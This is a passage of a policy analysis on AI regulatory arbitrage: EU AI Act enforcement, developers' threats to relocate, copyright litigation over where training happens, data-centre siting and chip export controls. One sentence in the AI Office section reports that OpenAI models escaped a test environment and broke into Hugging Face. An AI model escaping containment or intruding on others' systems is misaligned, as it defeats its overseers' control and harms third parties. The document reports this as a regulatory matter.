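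Ireland now handles a large part of European privacy enforcement against AI companies, much of it through negotiation. The Data Protection Commission's *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Innovation* (2026) covers five years of this supervision. The regulator says the work has significantly improved compliance (Woollacott, 2026, *Ireland's DPC reports a 'significant' increase in AI-related engagements*).

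The Data Protection Commission's *DPC statement on AI agents, other personalized intelligence tools* (4 December 2026) describes a recent example. Several global technology companies had planned to train AI models on private messages that their AI agents could read. After the DPC told them in discussions that this would break the GDPR, they promised not to. A formal inquiry would probably have taken years, and the training would have gone ahead in the meantime. However, the statement does not name the companies, and outsiders cannot easily check whether they keep their word.

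### Who enforces the AI Act

The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, divides enforcement differently. The Commission's AI Office alone enforces the duties on general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT. Providers of the most capable models have extra duties to evaluate them and assess their risks. National authorities enforce most of the rules on AI systems built for particular uses, including "high-risk" ones such as software that screens job applicants. *Enforcement of the AI Act* (Marcelin, 2026) reports that researchers consider the national part dominant and expect it to make enforcement uneven.

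Each member state had until 2 August 2025 to name at least two authorities. A market surveillance authority checks AI systems already on sale and can impose fines. A notifying authority approves the private bodies that assess some high-risk systems before sale. *Who Oversees AI in the EU?* (2025) found that most states were behind schedule a week before the deadline. Ten months after it had passed, on 17 June 2026, the non-profit Future of Life Institute counted as follows:

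| Progress | Member states |
|---|---|
| Both authorities named | 9 |
| One named, or plans announced or before parliament | 12 |
| Neither named | 6 |

On that count, at least 18 of the 27 states missed the deadline. *There are around 2,000 AI market surveillance authorities in the EU*, by the law firm CMS, gives the opposite impression, saying that states did notify their authorities. The difference may lie in what each source counts, because a government can list its existing regulators without passing the law that gives them powers over AI. Some authorities were at work by late 2026, since member states compared their experience of market surveillance at an EU meeting on 18 November.

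The gaps have mattered less because the EU also postponed the high-risk duties. According to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), duties for stand-alone high-risk systems start on 2 December 2027, 16 months later than planned, and those for AI built into regulated products start on 2 August 2028, a delay of one year. The Commission argued that companies still lacked the technical standards they needed to comply. The delay applies to everyone, as with the trading-book rules.

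### Does a central enforcer remove the reason to shop around?

A developer of general-purpose models has little to gain by moving its office within the EU. If it moves from Dublin to Vilnius, it still answers to the AI Office under the same rules and penalties, so the compliance cost it escapes (*C* in the earlier condition for moving) is zero. Having no European office doesn't help either, since the AI Act covers models sold in the EU wherever the developer is based.

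The EU had already centralised some enforcement of its online platform law in this way, after years of complaints about Ireland. Under the Digital Services Act, the Commission itself supervises the largest platforms and search engines. In September 2026 it added ChatGPT to the list as a very large search engine (Kitson, 2026, *Brussels places ChatGPT under the Digital Services Act*). The Commission had also proposed in November 2025 that the AI Office should supervise AI systems built by the developer of the underlying model, which would take more work away from national authorities.

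But a central enforcer can also be permissive, and every developer then benefits. The AI Office has had its full powers only since 2 August 2026. It can now evaluate models, restrict their access to the market and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). Its evaluation unit had 36 staff when those powers began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*), a small team to check the claims of companies that each employ thousands of people.

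The AI Office started quickly, sending its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (Mätzler). By November it was pressing OpenAI and Anthropic for details of recent safety incidents, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). In one of these incidents, in July, OpenAI models escaped a test environment and broke into the AI company Hugging Face. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) points to a legal difficulty with that case, because the Act generally exempts testing before a model's release.

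If the AI Office is lenient with a developer, nobody can play the role that the eight objecting authorities played in the WhatsApp case. Whistleblowers and rival companies can complain to it, and independent experts advise it, but no national authority can outvote it. The Commission must also consider trade and industrial policy. In September 2026, its leaders had not decided whether to tighten AI regulation, given the economic and geopolitical harm that acting alone might cause. Developers that once had reason to look for a lenient member state now have more reason to lobby the Commission.

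Companies have more room to choose between countries for high-risk systems, though less than under the GDPR. The AI Act has no one-stop-shop for these systems, so a company based in a lenient state can still face action by regulators in any other state where it sells. Certification may be the weak point, because where the law requires an outside assessment, the company can pick an approved body in any member state and use the certificate throughout the EU. Shipowners choose classification societies in much the same way. The duties have not started, so it is too early to know whether AI companies will pick the most lenient assessor.

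Companies can also try to lighten their duties without changing country. In *Red Teaming AI Policy*, Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian (2025) describe tactics that comply with the wording of the Act but defeat its purpose. A company might add a human who approves whatever the software recommends, then argue that the system isn't autonomous enough to count as AI. It might also release a model under the exemption for scientific research. They cite an estimate that compliance can add up to 17% to development costs, which gives companies an incentive to avoid it. But they found little documentation of companies using these tactics under the Act so far. Most of their precedents come from other industries, such as a Chrysler model designed to count as a light truck under American environmental rules.

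## AI developers: threats to leave and what followed

AI developers have repeatedly told governments that strict rules will drive them to other countries. Their threat is more credible than most industries' because a developer can train a model on rented computers in one country, employ its researchers in another and sell access over the internet almost everywhere. If one country makes training expensive, the developer can train its next model abroad. The country then loses the jobs and investment but still gets the model and any risks it carries.

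In February 2025, the British government was consulting on a copyright exception that would let developers copy works for training unless the rightsholders opted out. OpenAI told the government it wanted a broader exception. Its *UK AI and Copyright Consultation Summary* (2025) warns that complex and expensive requirements "will give AI developers incentives to train models elsewhere". It predicts that researchers would follow the training abroad, and that developers would "deprioritize the market" if Britain demanded more disclosure than other countries. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) reports that OpenAI used the phrase "regulatory arbitrage" in a March 2025 filing to the US government.

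The British government had asked whether it should clarify the copyright status of models trained outside the UK. OpenAI's submission replied that copyright is territorial and that Britain should not restrict what is lawful elsewhere. If Britain accepted both arguments, a developer could train abroad, ignore British copyright and sell the model in London, while a rival that trained in Britain bore the full cost of complying. That is a good objection to rules based on where training happens, but not to rules based on where the model is sold. Britain was still weighing its options a year later, when the UK government's *Report on Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reviewed them again.

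A developer that threatens to leave might relocate its headquarters, staff or training. It might instead stay where it is but withhold a product from a country, losing sales there. Or it might do neither and use the threat to lobby for a softer rule.

### The rules in December 2026

Frontier developers are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models. The main Western rules for them differ widely.

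| Rule | Status | Main duties | Largest fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Binding, with fines possible since August 2026 | Evaluate models, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| California's SB 53 | Binding since January 2026 | Publish a safety framework and follow it, report critical safety incidents | $1 million per violation |
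| New York's RAISE Act | Signed in December 2025, due to take effect in January 2027 | Similar to California's, with incident reports within 72 hours | $1 million, or $3 million for a repeat violation |
| White House accord | Voluntary, signed in September 2026 | Form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of 2026 | None |

For a developer with $20 billion in revenue, the maximum EU fine is $600 million, or 600 times California's maximum for a single violation. The two state laws mostly require developers to write, publish and follow their own safety plans. None of the four rules requires a developer to get a licence before training a model.

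### What developers said and did

In May 2023, while the European Parliament was tightening the draft AI Act, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company would try to comply but would stop operating in the EU if it could not. Two days later he wrote that OpenAI had no plans to leave. The company opened a Dublin office that year and signed the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models in 2025.

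*Time* magazine reported in June 2023 that OpenAI had also lobbied EU officials in 2022 not to treat general-purpose models as high-risk in themselves. The final AI Act gave such models separate duties. Several governments and other companies also wanted lighter treatment, so it is hard to say how much OpenAI's threat to leave contributed.

OpenAI briefly withdrew from one European market, blocking ChatGPT in Italy after the privacy regulator's 2023 order. It restored the service four weeks later, once it had added privacy notices and controls.

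A similar argument took place in California in 2024 over SB 1047, a bill covering models that cost more than $100 million to train. It would have required developers to have a safety protocol, be able to shut a model down and undergo outside audits. It would also have let the state's attorney general sue over serious harm. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, wrote in August that the bill would lead engineers and entrepreneurs to leave the state. Its sponsor, Senator Scott Wiener, replied that this made no sense, because the bill would apply to any developer doing business in California, wherever it was based. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September. He noted in his veto message that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies, but his main objection was that the bill singled out the largest models whether or not they were used in risky settings.

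Newsom signed SB 53, a milder successor, a year later. Anthropic endorsed it. OpenAI asked California to accept compliance with federal or European arrangements in place of the state's own requirements, but did not threaten to leave. Both companies still have their headquarters in San Francisco.

Meta refused to sign the EU's AI code of practice in July 2025. Its global affairs chief, Joel Kaplan, said that Europe was "heading down the wrong path on AI" and that the code went beyond the AI Act. Meta went on selling in Europe. The Act binds the company whether or not it signs the code, so by refusing it gave up only one way of showing compliance.

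Developers have often withheld products, usually for less than a year:

| Product | First release | Release in the EU | Reason the company or regulator gave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's Bard chatbot | March 2023 | July 2023 | Irish regulator wanted more information on privacy |
| Anthropic's Claude website | July 2023 | May 2024 | No specific rule |
| Meta's Llama 3.2 models that handle images | September 2024 | Licence excludes EU companies and residents | "Unpredictable" regulation |
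| Apple Intelligence on iPhones | October 2024 | March 2025 | Competition rules on opening up its devices |
| OpenAI's Sora video generator | December 2024 | February 2025 | No specific rule |

All of these decisions came before August 2025, when the AI Act's duties on general-purpose models took effect. Companies complained mostly about privacy and competition rules. Britain had kept nearly the same privacy law as the EU, yet Bard and the Claude website reached British users months before EU users. Companies may have expected a more relaxed regulator in Britain, or may just have wanted to start in English. Sora, however, came late to Britain as well as the EU.

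No frontier developer is known to have relocated because of AI rules. The Chinese start-up Manus, which builds AI agents, moved its headquarters to Singapore in 2025, but press reports linked the move to American limits on chip exports and on investment in Chinese AI. Abiri cites a survey by the industry group Tech Nation in which 43% of British founders said they were actively considering moving their headquarters abroad. The survey measured intentions, and Tech Nation stressed shortages of capital and skilled staff in its evidence.

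### Where the rule attaches

Wiener's reply to OpenAI applies even more clearly to the AI Act. Article 2 covers models sold in the EU from anywhere in the world. It also covers providers and professional users outside the EU if their AI system's output is used in the EU. Recital 22 gives the example of a European company that hires a foreign contractor to run a high-risk system and send back the results. Without the rule on output, the company could avoid the Act by keeping the system abroad.

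Article 53 of the EU AI Act requires providers selling a general-purpose model in the EU to have a policy for complying with EU copyright law. Recital 106 says this applies regardless of where the copying for training took place. The stated aim is to stop developers gaining an advantage in the EU by training under weaker copyright rules. However, a recital only helps to interpret a law, and lawyers disagree about how far the Article 53 duty can reach copying done abroad.

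The opposite approach failed in a British case. Getty Images, a photo agency, sued Stability AI in January 2023 for using its photographs to train the image generator Stable Diffusion. Stability, an English company, accepted that at least some of Getty's images had been used. Training involved downloading a copy of each image to storage and then making temporary copies in the chips' memory. But British copyright law covers copying in the UK, and Stability said all the copying had happened on Amazon computers abroad.

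The High Court's *Getty Images (US) Inc & Ors v Stability AI Limited* (2025) records that Getty dropped its training claim shortly before closing submissions because there was no evidence that the training had taken place in the UK. The judge therefore never decided whether training on copyrighted images without permission is unlawful. The University of London's *AI, Copyright and the Limits of UK Law* (2026) points out that the claim failed because of where the computers were located, even though Stability had developers in Britain.

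Getty also argued that the model itself was an infringing import. Under British law, importing an article can infringe copyright if making it in the UK would have done so. The court disagreed because the model's parameters had never contained a copy of Getty's works, according to Sidley's *The UK's First Copyright vs. AI Decision*. In December 2025 the judge gave Getty permission to appeal, calling the question novel and important, with potentially far-reaching consequences for AI models (High Court's *Getty Images (US), Inc & Ors v Stability AI Ltd* (2025)).

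The Court of Appeal was due to hear Getty's appeal in November 2026, according to Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty’s appeal won’t address all UK AI copyright questions*. The appeal does not revive the training claim, but if Getty wins, a developer that trained its model abroad could still be liable for bringing it into Britain. Copyright would then work more like a condition of market access.

Getty did win part of its trade mark claim, because some of the model's images carried versions of Getty's watermarks. This claim depended on what users in the UK could generate, so the use of computers abroad did not defeat it.

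Nothing in the judgment suggests that Stability chose foreign computers to escape British copyright. Academics in Germany had developed the original method, and Stability gave two of them access to computers it rented from Amazon. But a developer that does want to avoid British copyright now has a cheap way to do it. It could still be sued where the copying took place, as Pinsent Masons notes, and Getty is suing Stability in the United States.

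### Would leaving the EU pay?

A developer that stops selling in the EU has almost no moving costs or penalties, so the earlier condition for moving depends mainly on whether the compliance cost it escapes (*C*) exceeds the profit it loses (*R*).

Take a developer with annual revenue of $20 billion, about the annualised figure that OpenAI's finance chief gave for the end of 2025. Frontier developers generally don't publish their revenue from the EU. Google's parent company, Alphabet, earned about 29% of its 2024 revenue in Europe, the Middle East and Africa combined, so 15% is a reasonable guess for the EU alone. The cost of training is the same whether or not Europeans buy the model. By leaving, the developer loses its European revenue minus the cost of serving those customers. If it keeps 40 cents of each dollar (another guess), then

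*R* = $20 billion × 15% × 40% = $1.2 billion a year

Published estimates of compliance costs are poor. Yew and colleagues cite a figure of up to €400,000 for some systems and models, besides the 17% of development costs mentioned earlier. Both estimates were made before the EU settled the duties for general-purpose models. Training costs are uncertain too. Abiri gives roughly $100 million for American models comparable to one that the Chinese developer DeepSeek released in January 2025, but spending has grown since. The table therefore shows results under several assumptions.

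| Basis for the estimate | Compliance cost a year | Does leaving the EU pay? |
|---|---|---|
| Highest published figure for one system | about $0.5 million | No |
| 100 specialists at $500,000 each | $50 million | No |
| 17% of a $1 billion training run | $170 million | No |
| 17% of a $10 billion development budget | $1.7 billion | Yes |

The last row is not realistic. At $500,000 each, $1.7 billion would pay for 3,400 compliance specialists, about 94 for each of the 36 people in the AI Office's evaluation unit. Most of a frontier developer's budget goes on chips and electricity, and the work of testing and documenting a model does not grow in proportion to that spending. On the other three estimates, staying in the EU is more profitable than leaving even if the EU provides 7.5% of revenue instead of the assumed 15%.

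The developer could also keep selling and ignore the rules. The maximum fine would be $600 million, so if compliance costs $50 million, ignoring the rules is cheaper on average when the chance of receiving that fine is below about 8%. If compliance costs $170 million, the threshold is 28%. A developer may reasonably doubt that a small office would catch it and impose the maximum fine, so weak enforcement is a more plausible danger than departure. However, the AI Office can also restrict a model's access to the market, which would cost the developer the same $1.2 billion as leaving.

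Moving its headquarters would not change this sum, but a developer could avoid a rule tied to the place of training by training abroad. For example, if Britain required training-data licences that cost a developer $100 million, and renting computers in another country cost an extra $5 million, the developer would save $95 million by training there and could still sell in Britain.

A developer that stays in the European market may not have to change its product everywhere. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) describes a disagreement about this. One view is that a developer can sell the same model worldwide and give only European customers the full risk assessments and disclosures, which is cheap because the model is already built. The other is that the safety measures in the EU's code apply to the model itself,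 and making a separate version for each market costs too much. The second view seems stronger for rules on evaluation and security, and the first for paperwork. Under either view, the developer has little reason to leave the European market.

### Small and open-weight developers

Leaving a market can make more financial sense for a small company. Suppose a start-up sells €500,000 of a high-risk AI system in the EU each year and keeps 40%, or €200,000, after the cost of serving customers. If compliance costs €400,000 a year, it should stop selling there or never start. Regulators can prevent some of these exits by exempting small companies. California's SB 53, for example, applies most of its duties only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

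An open-weight developer publishes a model's parameters for anyone to download, often for free, so it may lose very little revenue by excluding a country. Meta's Llama licence shows how easily a developer can do this. The exclusion doesn't affect Meta's advertising business in Europe, and Europeans can still use products that other companies build with the model.

But excluding a country on paper doesn't keep the model out. Users downloaded the open version of Stable Diffusion more than 200,000 times within about two months of its release, according to a press release quoted in the Getty judgment. Once copies are on thousands of computers, a regulator cannot recall them, and a developer with no European sales or assets has little that Europe can seize. The AI Act also exempts open models from some duties unless they pose systemic risk, so their developers have fewer obligations to avoid.

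### Does regulation slow developers down?

The estimates above cover money but not time, which developers often say matters more. Abiri disputes the claim that safety rules slow companies enough to make a country lose its lead in AI. Part of the evidence is IBM's report that adopting common standards for recording where data came from cut by 58% the time needed to clear outside data for use.

Most of the remaining evidence comes from other industries. Britain's financial regulator lets companies test new products under supervision, which cut the average authorisation time by 40%. The US Food and Drug Administration's median review time for new drugs fell from 26.6 months before a 1992 reform to about 9.9 months in the decade from 2012. A review of 58 studies found that environmental rules tended to encourage innovation.

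These examples show that well-run regulation can be faster than badly run regulation. They are weaker evidence on whether a regulated developer is faster than an unregulated one, which is the claim AI companies make. Drug reviews sped up partly because companies began paying fees that funded more reviewers. The financial regulator chose which companies could take part in its tests, so those companies may have been stronger to begin with. IBM adopted its data standards as part of its own management programme.

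Abiri concedes that bad rules do slow companies, and cites the US Dodd-Frank Act, which raised banks' costs by more than $50 billion a year. Ninety percent of small banks reported higher compliance costs. In China, regulators held back Baidu's ERNIE Bot for about six months for a security assessment, although most leading Chinese models later cleared the process within weeks.

Abiri also says that leads in AI do not last, citing one comparison in which the best American model's advantage over the best Chinese one shrank from 9.3% to 1.7% in about a year. If leads last only months, a six-month delay could erase a developer's whole lead. Abiri responds that such a short lead does little for national security. That is plausible for a government, but a company can win many customers in six months.

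The evidence on time is therefore weaker than the evidence on cost. The best test would compare release dates for similar models before and after a rule took effect, both for developers the rule covered and for those it didn't. The delays in Europe suggest that a rule can postpone a launch in one market by several months without stopping the developer from launching elsewhere.

### Are rules lighter where the industry is larger?

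Governments that host AI developers might write lighter rules for fear of losing them, even if no developer moves. Schwab and colleagues provide some of the data needed to check this. They mapped provisions in twenty jurisdictions, including the EU, that matter for general-purpose AI but host no frontier developer. Sixteen had provisions in at least three of the four areas studied (risk assessment, evaluation, prohibitions and incident reporting). But only 22% of the provisions were in binding law, and none of the jurisdictions outside the EU required model developers to evaluate their models.

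Rules can therefore be weak even where no frontier developer is present to threaten to leave. Likely reasons include a lack of expertise and doubts about whether a small market can make demands of a foreign company. Most of the bodies responsible had mandates that predated general-purpose AI. However, the study cannot show whether rules get lighter as the industry gets larger, because it leaves out the United States and China, where nearly all the large developers are.

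Adding those countries gives a mixed picture. The US federal government relies on voluntary commitments, which fits the idea that a large industry gets lighter treatment. But California, which hosts more of the leading developers than any other state, has a binding law, and China has required security assessments since 2023. Among countries without a frontier developer, Kenya and Nigeria are drafting some of the most demanding duties for providers. Those countries have few AI jobs to lose, but they may also struggle to make a foreign company obey. A fair comparison would have to track how each rule changed as the local industry grew, and separate a law's requirements from how often regulators enforce them.

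### What could still make a developer leave

Developers have not left over the rules that governments adopted, but lobbying had already softened some of those rules. California's governor vetoed SB 1047, so nobody knows what developers would have done under it. Because developers' unfulfilled threats to leave were about mild rules, they are only limited evidence of how developers would respond to a harsh one.

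Staff could make moving easier than the estimates suggest. A frontier developer depends on a fairly small number of researchers, and if they left for another country, much of the company's value would go with them. OpenAI told the British government that talent gathers where companies train their models. Stability had staff in Britain and computers elsewhere, though, so researchers need not work where the models are trained. But many frontier researchers live around San Francisco, and a developer that moved away might lose them to a nearby rival.

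Secrecy may be a stronger reason to leave. In its British submission, OpenAI said that having to list individual works or web addresses used in training would expose trade secrets. If disclosure helped rivals enough to cut the worldwide revenue of the $20 billion developer by 5%, it would lose $400 million in annual profit at the same 40% margin. That is less than the $1.2 billion it earns in the EU. But a country that provides only 4% of its revenue brings in $320 million in profit, so the developer would do better to leave. A small country that acts alone in demanding sensitive information therefore takes a bigger risk, unless it can convince developers that it will keep the information confidential.

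A licence that regulators might refuse, or a compulsory pause in training, could cost far more than any of the rules now in force. Suppose a pause cost the same developer a quarter of a year's revenue:

$20 billion × 25% × 40% = $2 billion

If the EU alone imposed the pause as a condition of selling there, the developer would save $2 billion by leaving and lose $1.2 billion, so it should leave. If the United States joined in and the two markets together provided 70% of the developer's revenue, leaving would cost $5.6 billion a year, so it should accept the pause. It might still refuse if it expected a rival outside both markets to keep training and take a lead worth more than the lost sales.

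## AI data centres: what decides where compute is built and used

Stability AI's training fell outside British copyright law because the computers were abroad. How easily other developers could avoid a rule this way depends on whether they must build a data centre, can rent space in one, or only need to send a finished model across a border.

### Buildings, rented chips and model files

*The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) estimates that a typical large data centre takes about 22 months to get from approval to running chips in the United Arab Emirates, 24 in the United States, 34 in Britain and 42 in Germany, not counting early planning and land permits. Individual projects vary a lot. OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, switched on its first phase in 13 months, while the American company Colt opened a smaller data centre in Mumbai six years after buying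 the land.

A data centre's building stays where it is, but chips and other computing equipment make up about 80% of the upfront cost, and owners replace them every three to six years. An owner who comes to dislike a country's rules can therefore install the next generation of chips in another country.

A workload is a computing job, such as a training run, and a developer can send one to rented chips in another country within days if the chips are free. It has to copy the training data there first. The finished model is much smaller, because it is just a file of numbers (the parameters). The time to copy either one is

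*time* = 8 × *size in bytes* / *connection speed in bits per second*

The sizes below are illustrative.

| What the developer copies | Size | At 10 gigabits a second | At 100 megabits a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | 100 terabytes | 22 hours | 3 months |
| Finished model with a trillion parameters | 1 terabyte | 13 minutes | 22 hours |

Training a model can take months and hundreds of millions of dollars, but sending it to another country over a good connection can take less than an hour. A rule that covers only the place of training no longer applies to the model after the move.

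Training a frontier model and serving its users also need different kinds of site. Training takes tens of thousands of chips that constantly exchange results, so developers prefer to put them in one place or a few closely linked ones. Distance from users matters little. Developers can spread the work of answering users over many smaller sites, and it helps if those sites are near the users. But a signal in optical fibre takes only about 65 milliseconds to travel from Frankfurt to Virginia and back, which a person waiting several seconds for a chatbot's answer would barely notice. Privacy rules and customers' own policies are probably stronger reasons than connection speed to keep this work in a particular country.

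The main obstacle to moving a frontier training run is finding enough free chips elsewhere. By December 2025 the Abilene site was running an estimated 100,000 Nvidia GB200 chips, and very few places outside the United States could have taken over a training run of that size.

### Where the chips are

In 2025 the United States hosted about 75% of the world's high-performance AI compute, China 14% and the European Union less than 5%, according to Phillips-Robins and colleagues. Europe's major publicly reported AI data centres together appeared to have less computing power than the one Amazon built for Anthropic at New Carlisle, Indiana. Australia, Italy and South Korea had no publicly known large cluster in operation.

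The American share is lower when all computing capacity is counted, not just AI clusters. Synergy Research Group put it at 54% of the worldwide total in 2025. The AI figure is more relevant to rules on frontier models. Either share could shift quickly, because companies and governments were on course to spend almost $1 trillion on data centres in 2026.

Ownership is also concentrated, so a few companies largely decide where data centres are built. Google alone holds roughly a quarter of the world's AI computing power.

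### Why a delay costs more than expensive power

To find out what drives those decisions, Phillips-Robins and colleagues modelled the finances of a 100-megawatt data centre over twelve years of operation in each of ten countries. In the United States, the data centre is worth about $10 billion over its life. The table shows how much of that value it would lose under various changes.

| Change | Lost value |
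|---|---|
| Opening one year late | about $550 million |
| Electricity price doubles | $441 million |
| State tax incentives end | $338 million |
| Opening three months late | $178 million |
| 20% tariff on servers, with buyers bearing 60% of it | $172 million |
| Hot climate instead of Finland's | $60 million |

A delay is expensive because the site could earn nearly $200 million a month at full capacity. Chips cost about the same everywhere, so cheap land and labour affect only a small part of the bill.

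The electricity grid is the usual cause of delay. Connecting a new power source to the American grid took five years on average in 2023, compared with less than two in the early 2000s. Large transformers take more than two years to arrive. Many developers therefore burn gas on site, which can let them open a year or more sooner. On-site gas power costs more than grid power, and one of the biggest turbine makers has sold out through 2028. In the Emirates, officials can direct state-owned utilities to serve an AI project first.

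The results depend on many assumptions, as the researchers acknowledge, and the ten countries do not include China, Malaysia or Saudi Arabia. The ranking also changes easily, since a one-year delay would drop the United States from second, behind the Emirates, to fifth. The finding that time matters most is more reliable than the ranking, because it follows from how much revenue the chips bring in.

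It also gives a way to judge when a safety rule might drive a data centre abroad. Suppose a country requires the operator of a 100-megawatt site to spend $10 million a year on security and record-keeping. That is $120 million over twelve years, less than the cost of opening three months late. An American operator that avoided the rule by building in Germany would wait about 18 months longer to run its chips and lose roughly $800 million. But if the rule required a licence that took a year to obtain, the wait would cost more than four times as much as the compliance work, so slow approval gives operators much more reason to leave than strict requirements do.

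### Whose law reaches a foreign data centre

A data centre, like a leased aircraft, can be subject to the laws of two countries. The country where it stands has the first claim to regulate it, but the country where its operator is headquartered can also give the operator orders. The United States and China both have laws requiring their companies to hand over data wherever they store it.

In *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?*, Richardson, Yi and colleagues (2026) tried to measure how often this happens. They searched public sources for 193 countries and found 775 data-centre projects outside the United States, with existing and planned investment of $360 billion. They recorded who ran each project or provided its cloud services. Private, public and mixed ownership were about equally common, but the study focused on operators because they can see and control what happens on the machines.

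| Operator | Share of projects | Share of investment | Share of investment in AI projects |
|---|---|---|---|
| American | 18% | 48% | 56% |
| Chinese | 8% | 5% | 0% |
| From the host country | 10% | 11% | 19% |
| From another country | 12% | almost none | 0% |
| Not identified | 53% | 36% | 25% |

American companies ran fewer than a fifth of the projects but accounted for nearly half of the investment, because their projects were the biggest. Their true share of investment could be from 48% to 84%, depending on who runs the projects with no identified operator. It is probably nearer the lower end. Amazon, Microsoft and Google are easy to recognise in a press report, so the unidentified operators are more likely to be small local firms.

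The data also stop in the third quarter of 2024, before the largest Gulf projects, and include plans that may never go ahead. Investment is only a rough measure of computing power, and China publishes little about its own data centres.

Combining this study with the 2025 country shares gives a rough idea of how much compute American law could reach. About 11% of AI compute was outside both the United States and China. If American companies operated 56% of that, as they did of the AI projects in the sample, they would add about 6 percentage points to the 75% on American soil:

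75% + (11% × 56%) ≈ 81%

The two sources measure different things at different dates, so the figure could easily be several points out. It still suggests that a developer renting from a large cloud provider abroad often remains within reach of Washington. Whether Washington could use that reach is less certain, since the host country may object and the company may resist. (Some researchers want cloud providers to help enforce AI rules for this reason.)

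A data centre in orbit would have something close to a ship's flag, because under Article VIII of the Outer Space Treaty the country that registers a space object keeps jurisdiction over it. An operator might look for a permissive registry, but Article VI requires countries to authorise and supervise their own companies' activities in space. In January 2026 SpaceX asked the US Federal Communications Commission for permission to launch up to a million satellites that would work as data centres. It would have trouble escaping American law by registering them elsewhere, since it is an American company launching from American soil.

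### Do data laws move data centres?

Many countries restrict the transfer of personal data abroad, which gives companies a reason to process the data within the country. *The Impact of Data Transfer Restrictions on Data Centre Geography* (Kässi and Lehdonvirta, 2026) tests whether these laws lead to more data centres. The study provides some of the most direct evidence on how laws affect where computing is done.

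The study covers 158 countries from 2010 to 2024. Kässi and Lehdonvirta used a language model to grade each country's law from 0 (no restriction) to 6 (a regulator must approve every transfer), and checked a random sample of 20 laws by hand. The GDPR is at level 4. During the period 71 countries adopted a law at least that strict, in different years, so the researchers could compare each of them with countries that had not yet done so or never did. In simplified form, the equation was

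Δ*Y* = *country effect* + *year effect* + *βD* + *error*

where Δ*Y* is the yearly change in a country's number of data centres, *D* is 1 once the strict law is in place and 0 before, and *β* is the effect of the law. The country effect allows for lasting differences, such as Germany always building more than Malta, and the year effect for worldwide booms.

| Countries | Extra data centres a year | Standard error | Change from earlier average |
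|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.68 | 0.97 | +21% |
| Economy close to consumers | 1.33 | 0.66 | +33% |
| Economy far from consumers | 0.08 | 0.29 | about +3% |
| Higher GDP | 1.05 | 0.58 | +22% |
| Lower GDP | 0.01 | 0.04 | No measurable effect |

The average effect is positive but too imprecise to be very informative, with a 95% confidence interval from about −1.2 to +2.6 data centres a year. The effect is clearest in countries whose industries sell mainly to final consumers and therefore handle a lot of personal data. The result for richer countries is weaker. That result was stronger in a January 2026 draft by Kässi and Lehdonvirta, which used a different set of countries, so it warrants some caution.

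Governments that pass data laws may also be trying to attract data centres in other ways, such as with subsidies. A check on cryptocurrency mining sites, which benefit from the same subsidies but handle no personal data, found that the laws had no effect on them. The main result also held after controlling for the quality of each country's legal system and regulation.

The laws could have pulled data centres away from neighbouring countries rather than adding to the total. Kässi and Lehdonvirta counted data centre openings in the rest of a country's region and found no change after the country tightened its law. They did not test for moves between distant regions, such as from Europe to North America, which they consider unlikely because users need data centres nearby. That assumption is reasonable for many online services but not for AI training.

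Other studies have found that the GDPR reduced companies' use of computing, which seems to contradict these results. Kässi and Lehdonvirta reconcile the two by treating the law as a quota. In a hypothetical case, a company uses 100 units of compute, 10 of them at home. A new law in effect forces it to do 40% of the work at home, where computing costs more, so it cuts its total to 90 units and uses 36 of them at home. Its total computing falls by 10%, but its demand for local data centres more than triples.

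These findings are only indirect evidence about AI safety rules. A data law draws computing into the country that passes it, because the data belong to that country's residents and the company wants to keep serving them. A safety rule tied to the place of training would push computing out, and the study has no example of such a rule. The study also counts sites of every size and purpose, so a cluster of 100,000 AI chips counts the same as an ordinary commercial data centre. It still supports the idea that companies will build data centres where the law attaches to customers in a valuable market, but the effect is small, at about one extra data centre a year even in the countries that responded most.

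### Chips that Chinese companies could rent but not buy

Export controls have more visibly changed where computing work is done. In October 2022 the United States barred sales to China of the most advanced AI chips, most of which Nvidia designs. A year later it also required licences for sales to companies headquartered in China, wherever they operate, so a Chinese company's Malaysian subsidiary could not buy the chips either. But the controls applied to shipping chips, so a Chinese company could still rent chips that a Malaysian company had bought legally.

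The *Wall Street Journal* reported in June 2025 that one company had rented about 300 servers with Nvidia chips in a Malaysian data centre to train an AI model. In March, four of its engineers flew from Beijing to Kuala Lumpur, each with 15 hard drives of training data in a suitcase, because sending the data over the internet would have taken too long and might have attracted attention. They planned to train the model in Malaysia and take it home. The company had earlier rented through a subsidiary in Singapore, but registered a new one in Malaysia as Singapore's checks got stricter.

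In November 2025 the same newspaper reported that the Shanghai company INF Tech had gained access to about 2,300 of Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips in Jakarta, owned by an Indonesian telecoms company. The *Financial Times* reported that month that Alibaba and ByteDance, two of China's biggest technology companies, were training models in Southeast Asia. These reports show that large Chinese companies train models abroad, but not what share of Chinese training takes place there.

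The companies kept their headquarters, most of their staff and their customers in China. They sent only the workload abroad, and the model came back as a file. This is a clear case of regulatory arbitrage, but it differs from the case that worries AI regulators, in which a developer moves work abroad to escape its own government's safety rules. The Chinese companies wanted chips that a foreign government had kept from them, and they accepted a good deal of trouble to get them. A developer that only wanted to save some compliance costs would have less reason to send engineers abroad.

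The American response has been uneven:

- In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed that American cloud providers identify their foreign customers and report large training runs.
- In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule that would have capped chip exports to most countries, including Malaysia and Indonesia. The Trump administration announced in May that it would rescind the rule, two days before companies had to comply.
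- Guidance published at the same time warned that providers may need a licence if they know a Chinese customer will train a model for military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction. It left ordinary commercial training alone.
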